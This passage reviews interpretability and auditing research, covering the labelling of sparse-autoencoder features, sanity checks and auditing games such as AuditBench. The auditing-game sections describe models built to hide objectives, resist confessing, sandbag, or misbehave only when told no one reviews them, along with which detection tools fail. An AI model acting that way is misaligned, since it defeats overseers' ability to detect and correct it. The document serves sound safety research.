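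The last step can reveal errors that the earlier ones miss. If the prompts that most activate a group of neurons all convert kilometres to miles, "unit conversion" would be a sensible label and would correctly predict activity on new conversion prompts. But the 42-neuron community that Shilov and colleagues found contributes to both this conversion and prime factorisation, so "multiplication" fits it better. An ablation test limited to conversions would not show that the narrower label was wrong. The researcher also has to test related functions and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size.

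### Labels written by a language model

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the labels. They recorded feature activations on 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long with the active tokens marked, and asked what the excerpts had in common. They put the cost at about $200 per million features.

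If a feature is never active in the sample, there are no excerpts from which to label it. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15 per cent were inactive throughout the sample, compared with only 1 per cent on text closer to the SAE's training data. The choice of excerpts also affects the label. Labels based on only the strongest activations tended to be too narrow, while those based on the full range were sometimes too broad.

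The pipeline then scores each label by how well it predicts activity on other excerpts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate a neuron's activation on every token from the label alone, then scored the label by how well the estimates correlated with the real activations. Paulo and colleagues later introduced cheaper tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the active ones. Fuzzing cost about a fifth as much as the 2023 method, and its scores correlated more closely with human ratings of the labels (0.69, compared with 0.60).

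A label can score highly and still be much too broad, because these tests use a much higher proportion of activating excerpts than ordinary text contains. Suppose a label correctly classifies 90 per cent of the activating excerpts and 90 per cent of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.90. If the feature is active on only one in 1,000 ordinary excerpts, fewer than one in 100 of the ordinary excerpts that fit the label would activate it.

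A more direct check is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with a published label about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both are selected examples from a paper that promotes its own labelling method, but they show that a plausible label can fail completely.

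Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. To score such features, they steer the model and measure

S = average of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | ordinary text)],

where p(z | text) is the probability that a language model gives to the description z after reading the text. If steering raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.08, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. Features that scored poorly on fuzzing did slightly better than average on this measure. A researcher who discarded every feature with a poor input-based label would therefore lose some that have a clear effect on the output.

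### Whether a labeller can find anything new

A labeller can propose only what it can already describe, so a search that starts without a catalogue may still end with familiar categories. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) makes a more general argument of this kind. It assumes that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and warns that researchers tend to see human-like concepts in networks. One of its examples is OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron", whose activity matched human judgements of sentiment fairly well, but whose name makes it easy to overlook where the two differ. The paper recommends inventing new words for machine concepts.

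The argument against this pessimism is that a label must make predictions, which we can test. If the labeller gives an unfamiliar feature a familiar name, the predictions based on that name should fail on new inputs, as they did for the two labels in *SAEExplainer*.

How well this works depends on which inactive texts the test includes. A feature might be labelled "C code" but activate only on C code with an exploitable memory error. On 50 activating excerpts and 50 random inactive ones, the label would score almost 100 per cent, because few random texts contain C. If the test also included 50 excerpts of sound C code, the label would wrongly predict activation on all of them, and the score would fall to about 67 per cent. A researcher who doesn't suspect memory errors can still build the harder test by looking for texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, and can then examine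 how they differ from the texts that activate it.

Testing a label's predictions can therefore show that the label is bad without supplying a better one. A low score is also ambiguous. *DECODE* (2026) distinguishes failures of the SAE, such as a feature whose activating texts have no coherent pattern, from failures of the labeller, such as missing a topic or tone that the texts share. It notes that SAE features have no true explanation to check labels against. A feature for a new concept could easily be mistaken for either kind of failure.

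Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-text labels with a more precise, structured language in *Semantic Regexes* and found that the new labels were as accurate and more consistent. This consistency makes features easier to compare, but a fixed language presumably makes it harder to describe an unfamiliar function.

Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, to whom the concepts were new. This is good evidence that people can learn unfamiliar machine concepts. Chess is a favourable case, however, because experts already know the program's objective and can tell whether a move works.

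### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A good label should describe something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores reflect this, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and labelled a sample of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

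The labels for the random networks can be accurate. Even a random network gives the word "lion" a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a direction for it. The label "the word lion" would then predict the feature's activity on new text, although the feature reflects the input rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

Heap and colleagues could separate the two kinds of network by measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. They used the entropy

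H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "lion" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features. The difference in scores between trained and random networks was clearer in their smaller models, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models had also found that trained networks did better. Their result does mean that a high label score is not enough to claim a discovery. The researcher should also run the same search and labelling on a randomised copy of the network and show that the candidate differs from what the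 copy produces.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), finding named concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

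The last result is worrying because causal tests are supposed to be stricter than labels. But at a cosine similarity of 0.8, 36 per cent of a direction's squared length can still come from training. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The editing test also learns which features to change, so a good score shows that some combination of features controls a fact, but it doesn't show that each feature is a unit the model uses. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs.

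Their synthetic experiment is more directly relevant to unknown capabilities. They mixed 3,200 known features into 100-dimensional activations, making some features much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Real activations may be structured differently, but if the same holds for them, a rarely used capability is among the least likely to get its own feature.

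### Features that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features for Pythia-160M and only 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Even when they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

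Features with good labels did not always recur in the second SAE. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865 but no close counterpart there. A search based on one SAE is therefore likely to miss interpretable features that another would find. This problem was less severe for older SAEs, which use a penalty to keep activations sparse, than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

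A feature that does not recur may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features differed between SAEs, but together they covered much the same subspace in each one.

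For example, one SAE might represent a three-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses a direction halfway between all three. That direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with each of the others, so it would fail the 0.7 test even though it lies in the same subspace. When assessing a claim of discovery, a researcher should therefore check whether the subspace recurs before dismissing a candidate direction that doesn't.

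Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features matter less for predicting text. Removing a set of stable features harmed prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features more often described word fragments or punctuation. This justifies ignoring unstable features in a general account of the model, but ignoring them is risky in a search for rare capabilities. Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and a capability that is almost never active has little effect on average loss, however important it is when used.

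### Removing parts together

An ablation can miss a real module if another part does the same job. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, demonstrates this with a synthetic system of 24 components that have known roles. Three are critical on their own. Six form three redundant pairs, in which either member can do the work of both. Another six form three pairs that work only when both members are present. Four more are two components and their standby replacements, and the remaining five have little or no effect.

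The damage from an ablation I is

C(I) = E[(p₀ − p_I)²] / Var(p₀),

where p₀ and p_I are the system's output probabilities before and after the ablation. For a pair of components i and j, the interaction is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

Suppose removing either member of a redundant pair causes damage of 0.01, while removing both causes 0.30. Then J is 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.28. Someone who tested the components one at a time would see only the two 0.01 values and conclude that neither component mattered.

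In 20 versions of the system, removing single components was enough to rank the critical ones perfectly but gave no information about redundancy. Tomaszewski measured how well each method ranked redundant pairs by average precision, which is 1 if those pairs are all at the top. Assuming that the effects of single removals add up gave 0.011, which is no better than chance, since three of the 276 possible pairs are redundant. Tomaszewski then removed 56 pairs in each version and trained a model to predict the effect of removing the others. Its average precision was 0.541, and it got the sign of J right for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs.

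The additive assumption nevertheless predicted the effects of untested pairs more accurately on average, because most pairs do not interact. A method can therefore predict well on average and still miss exactly the pairs of interest. The learned model did not reliably identify the pairs that work only together. Removing either member of such a pair already does visible damage, so single ablations would find the components but not show that they form a pair.

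The system is small and artificial, but language models have similar redundancy, as in the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an". Testing every combination is impossible at scale, because 10,000 components form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Template-free search helps by proposing groups to remove together, but these groups may still leave out backups like those in the indirect-object circuit. To find them, a researcher could ablate the group, see which other parts become more influential, and remove those too.

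### False alarms among many candidates

Real modules with unknown functions are probably rare among the candidates a search returns, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in anomaly detection. Suppose five of 10,000 candidates are real. A test that detects 80 per cent of real modules and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other candidates would find four real modules and raise about 100 false alarms. Fewer than 4 per cent of the roughly 104 flagged candidates would be real.

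If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about three real modules and one false alarm would remain. But detection and fuzzing both rely on the same label, so a misleading label could pass both. If half of the false alarms passed the second test, about 50 would remain beside the three real modules. Repeating the search with another seed or ablating the group is more likely to catch different mistakes. Each further test also loses some real modules, and after three tests that each keep 80 per cent of them, only about half of the original five would be left.

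The assumed false-positive rate of 1 per cent may be far too low for a test based on labels. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' controls, training could change which texts activated each SAE feature only by adjusting a threshold, yet roughly 30 per cent of the features had label scores above 0.7. If a score above 0.7 counted as a discovery and false candidates passed at that rate, the 10,000 candidates would produce about 3,000 false alarms and still only four real modules.

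Running the test on a randomised copy of the model gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate, but the researcher can't tell from the total number of flags whether any of them are real. At a 1 per cent rate, 10,000 candidates would produce about 100 false alarms, and that number would typically vary by about 10. Four real modules would be too few to detect against that variation, so the researcher would have to investigate the flagged candidates individually.

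## Tests on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test a search method by planting a behaviour in a model, asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to identify it, and scoring the guess. They call this an auditing game. They can't calculate how often a search succeeds on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what it should have found.

A planted behaviour has to appear reliably in the right circumstances, but the auditor shouldn't be able to discover it just by asking the model. To test a tool, researchers also need to compare auditors who have it with equally good auditors who don't. Otherwise the tool may get credit for finding a behaviour that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

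### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, networks that rate answers during training in place of people. Reward models make mistakes, so an answer can score highly even though people don't want it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three identified it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

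In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the teams' success in the game to inspecting active SAE features, which is encouraging for template-free search. However, the teams also used several other techniques, so three successes out of four can't show how much the SAEs added. One of those techniques, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, later became one of the strongest tools in AuditBench.

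Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because nobody can investigate the same model again once they know the answer. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents, which made the game repeatable, but it still involved only one planted objective.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, each in a separate set of models. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

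The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training a model not to confess to them. In transcript distillation, the model learns from conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about tests that revealed the behaviour in a fictional model, whose identity it then adopts. To train against confession, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only examples of good replies to an interrogator, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalises replies that confess.

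The auditor is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent audits each model 16 times, so each of these overall success rates comes from 896 audits:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
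|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies results from an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
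| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results. Without this help, the agent often neglected the tool. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

### Tools that read or change activations

Five of the AuditBench tools work on activations. Two steer the model, one toward honesty and the other toward the kind of answer that prefilling produces. The logit lens treats an intermediate layer as the last one and shows which words the model would predict from it. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The fifth tool lists the labels of active SAE features.

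These tools raised the average success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, the rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on transcripts and then with SFT, it stayed at about 34 per cent. On models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points after document training and by 3.8 points after transcript training. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering were the most effective of the five tools, while the logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model.

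The scaffolded prompting tools clearly did better overall, but their advantage also depends on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of audits of document models with SFT and 82.6 per cent with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies an average of only about 31 per cent on transcript models. Documents are raw text, so prompting a document model to continue raw text is close to prompting it to repeat its training data. On the hardest models, which combined transcripts with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and none improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

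SAEs made a large difference on one document model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs without a tool and in eight with SAEs. The feature labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about particular policies. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded prompting tools. In another case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was writing code to pass specific test cases.

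This result is only limited evidence against template-free search. The agent read existing labels, which makes the SAE tool a form of template matching. The SAEs were also built for the original Llama, so they may miss anything the planting introduced. The tool covered only 50 general prompts, which might not activate a behaviour with a narrow trigger. A search that ignored the labels and grouped features from scratch could do better, but AuditBench did not include one.

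The scoring also allows nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the agent can have a high success rate and still raise many false alarms.

### When the model's own explanation is unreliable

A tool that reads a model's internals is most useful when asking the model doesn't work. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether asking worked by varying what their models were trained to say about themselves. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using hidden rules that each depend on one to four of those facts. For example, a model might use a car's colour, horsepower and other details to decide whether to buy it.

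Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned a confident but false explanation, and others learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases. The table shows average accuracy with different kinds of extra information:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
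| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the explanation was true, reading it worked best. When it was false or missing, relevance patching, the gradient-based method described earlier, gave the largest improvement. The margins are small, and each figure is uncertain by about two points, but Zhong and colleagues found a plausible reason for the difference. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in logit-lens scores. The logit lens mostly showed which facts the model had read. This is the gap described earlier between what activates a feature and what the feature does, and here it made the auditor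 less accurate.

Relevance patching still needs a chosen output to attribute. In this test, the output was the difference between "yes" and "no", and the auditor knew that a rule connected the ten facts to it.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Training can also reveal a behaviour that tests using prompts and activations have missed. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a model should need less training to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. They train only a small, random share of the weights on examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how readily it appears.

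The auditor collects a dataset D of a few hundred examples that show the behaviour openly. They train the model M for t steps while changing only a share p of the trainable weights, which gives a model M_{t,p}. A language model scores how strongly this version shows the behaviour on new prompts, and the auditor compares the score e with the score after training all the trainable weights:

R = e(M_{t,p}, D) / e(M_{t,1}, D).

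Kane and colleagues define recovered elicitability, R, as the behaviour's score after training some of the model's weights divided by its score after training all of them. If the behaviour scores 32 out of 100 after training 5 per cent of the weights and 50 after training all of them, R is 0.64. The share of weights trained matters because a model with too few adjustable weights learns nothing, while one with too many can learn the behaviour from scratch. The auditor then repeats the test with a model that should lack the behaviour, or with examples of a different behaviour.

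Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours in Qwen3-8B, such as ignoring risks or leaving a task unfinished. Each model showed its behaviour only when it was told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to separate these models from matched controls. With 5 per cent of the weights trained on examples that did not contain the trigger, all five models showed their behaviour more strongly than their controls. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know the trigger.

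The researchers also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with no deliberately planted behaviour. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. For a model this large, the 5 per cent refers to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers train while leaving the original ones fixed.

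Some of this contrast could come from the choice of behaviours. Developers usually train models to avoid anger and drug recommendations, so these behaviours may be harder to learn for reasons unrelated to a hidden tendency. A better-controlled comparison keeps the behaviour the same and changes the model. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, while two models of similar size, from the Qwen and OLMo families, do not. Training 15 to 25 per cent of the adapter was enough for Gemma to express about as much distress as after full training, but not for the other two.

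The auditor must still know the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, though an approximate description may be enough. To test a Qwen version of the AuditBench model that opposes AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used examples that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. Related examples of this kind separated all seven AuditBench models they tested from an ordinary Qwen model, most clearly at 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter. But they chose those seven partly because the planted behaviours were clear.

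Limited-parameter finetuning can therefore confirm a suspicion, but it doesn't search for unknown behaviours. An auditor could run it on hundreds of datasets, but this would still cover only a catalogue of suspected behaviours. A positive result would not identify the trigger or the parts of the network responsible, because the method changes a random selection of weights. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false positives or misses a behaviour. The best share of weights to change also varied, from 3 to 10 per cent for most of the first five behaviours to at least 10 per cent for leaving tasks unfinished.

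### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same behaviour with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that each model showed it about equally often. The behaviours were harmless, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military, and the models were small, with about one billion parameters. How easily the tools found a behaviour varied widely with the training method.

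One of the researchers' more realistic methods added the behaviour to the data for a stage of the model's original training. Models made this way were among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering. Behaviours were also harder to find in models that had learned them from the answers of another model with the planted behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 per cent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained directly. Comparing a planted model with a reference model generally worked better than examining it alone. Like the crosscoder results, this supports comparing models with a baseline. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

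In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for surprising answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30.

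The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and asked whether an edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language did not improve its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier because the tools often reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, which an auditor can notice. In natural cases, the cause is usually something in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it is connected to the behaviour. The ordinary-language descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

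This is serious evidence against tools that read activations, but the second agent already knew which behaviour to explain, and finding a behaviour that nobody has noticed is a different task. Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which the tool that describes activations had suggested an explanation. Claude Opus could guess every explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. However, one case was planning rhymes in advance, and a recent model's training data may well include that discovery.

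Some planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones because narrow training damages the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens revealed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The models also differed in their training methods, so damage may not be the cause. Still, an audit could fail partly because the test was badly made.

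Wang and colleagues propose repairing such models by averaging their weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted.

With q = 0.7, the model keeps 70 per cent of the change that training made. A lower q preserves more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to check both.

Unintended side effects of training can also reveal that a model has a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, because of an error in the training data, many of their KTO models sometimes continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. An auditor could have used this flaw to recognise many of the models without learning anything about their planted behaviour. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

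### Hidden capabilities and auditors who expect to find something

Most of these tests involve behaviours rather than capabilities. The original Llama can presumably flatter a user or argue against regulation if asked, and the planting changes when it does so. Finding such a change differs from finding a skill that nobody knew the model had.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), comes closer to that problem. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to conceal a capability. One team trained models to sandbag, and another had to identify them without knowing how they had been trained. The auditors were not allowed to work out which original model each one came from, because comparing the two could have revealed the missing ability. They could compare the models only with a weaker trusted model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models'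 outputs alone were not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

This test is harder and more realistic, but the auditors still knew what kind of deception to look for. Further training can sometimes recover a concealed capability. Kane and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities behind a password and found that a small amount of finetuning revealed them, though the finetuning also requires examples of the capability.

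The AuditBench agent also has the advantage of being told in its instructions that the model has a planted behaviour. It can keep looking until it finds something odd, and it never has to conclude that there is nothing to find. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A better test would include models with no planted behaviour and penalise the auditor for reporting one.

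### Removing an entry from a catalogue

None of these tests directly measures whether a method can find a mechanism missing from a catalogue. No published study appears to have removed a known circuit from a catalogue and compared how well different methods recover it. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design, and the mechanism would have developed in ordinary training instead of being planted.

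The Pythia models would suit a test that removes a known module from the catalogue, because their saved copies from training provide baselines. To remove induction heads, for example, researchers would have to delete the attention test for them, every feature label that refers to induction and any mention of it in other circuits. They would then give each method the same ordinary text and computing budget. Template matching would use the remaining entries. Baseline comparison would use copies saved at regular intervals, since choosing the copy from just before induction heads appeared would give away part of the answer.

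The same design could test all four ways for a capability to be absent:

| Kind of absence | How to test it |
|---|---|
| New function | Remove the entry for induction |
| Known function on different parts | Keep an entry that lists particular heads, and test a later copy in which other heads have taken over |
| New combination of known parts | Remove the indirect-object circuit but keep the entries for its heads |
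| Capability inactive on the tested inputs | Remove the entry and all text that activates the mechanism |

Each method would return a ranked list of candidates. If a list contained 10,000 candidates, with only one correct, and researchers could examine the top 100, a random ranking would place the correct one in that 100 in 1 per cent of trials. Researchers could repeat the test for 20 catalogue entries, removing one at a time. On average, a random ranking would find 0.2 of the 20 missing mechanisms, so a method that found 12 would clearly be working. Researchers should also test each method on copies of the model that lack the mechanism whose entry was removed, to see how often the method claims to have found it anyway.

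Scoring candidates by how many parts they share with the original circuit would be unfair, because different circuits can perform the same computation. Running a candidate circuit alone and comparing its output with the full model's can also mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026) made controlled changes to known circuits, including the one for indirect objects. They found that this kind of score can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size, because replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which its parts operate. Ablating the candidate in the full model, with the controls described earlier, would be a fairer test.

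Ordinary text also involves many mechanisms at once. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that existing methods can return a single circuit combining two mechanisms when given a mixture of two tasks. It proposes grouping examples that the model processes similarly before looking for circuits. The experiment should therefore check whether a method isolates the missing mechanism or returns it as part of a larger circuit.

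The researchers would also have to prevent the answer from leaking through the labels. A language model that labels the candidates has probably read about induction heads, so it could recognise one even after researchers remove the entry from the catalogue. They could test with a mechanism that was first described after the labeller's training data ends, or they could ignore names and require each method to predict which inputs activate the candidate and what effect removing it has.

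Even this experiment would probably overestimate how well the methods find unknown capabilities, because a catalogue contains only mechanisms that researchers have already found and described, often with similar methods. Failure would be easier to interpret, since a method that can't recover a well-documented mechanism is unlikely to find one that nobody has described.
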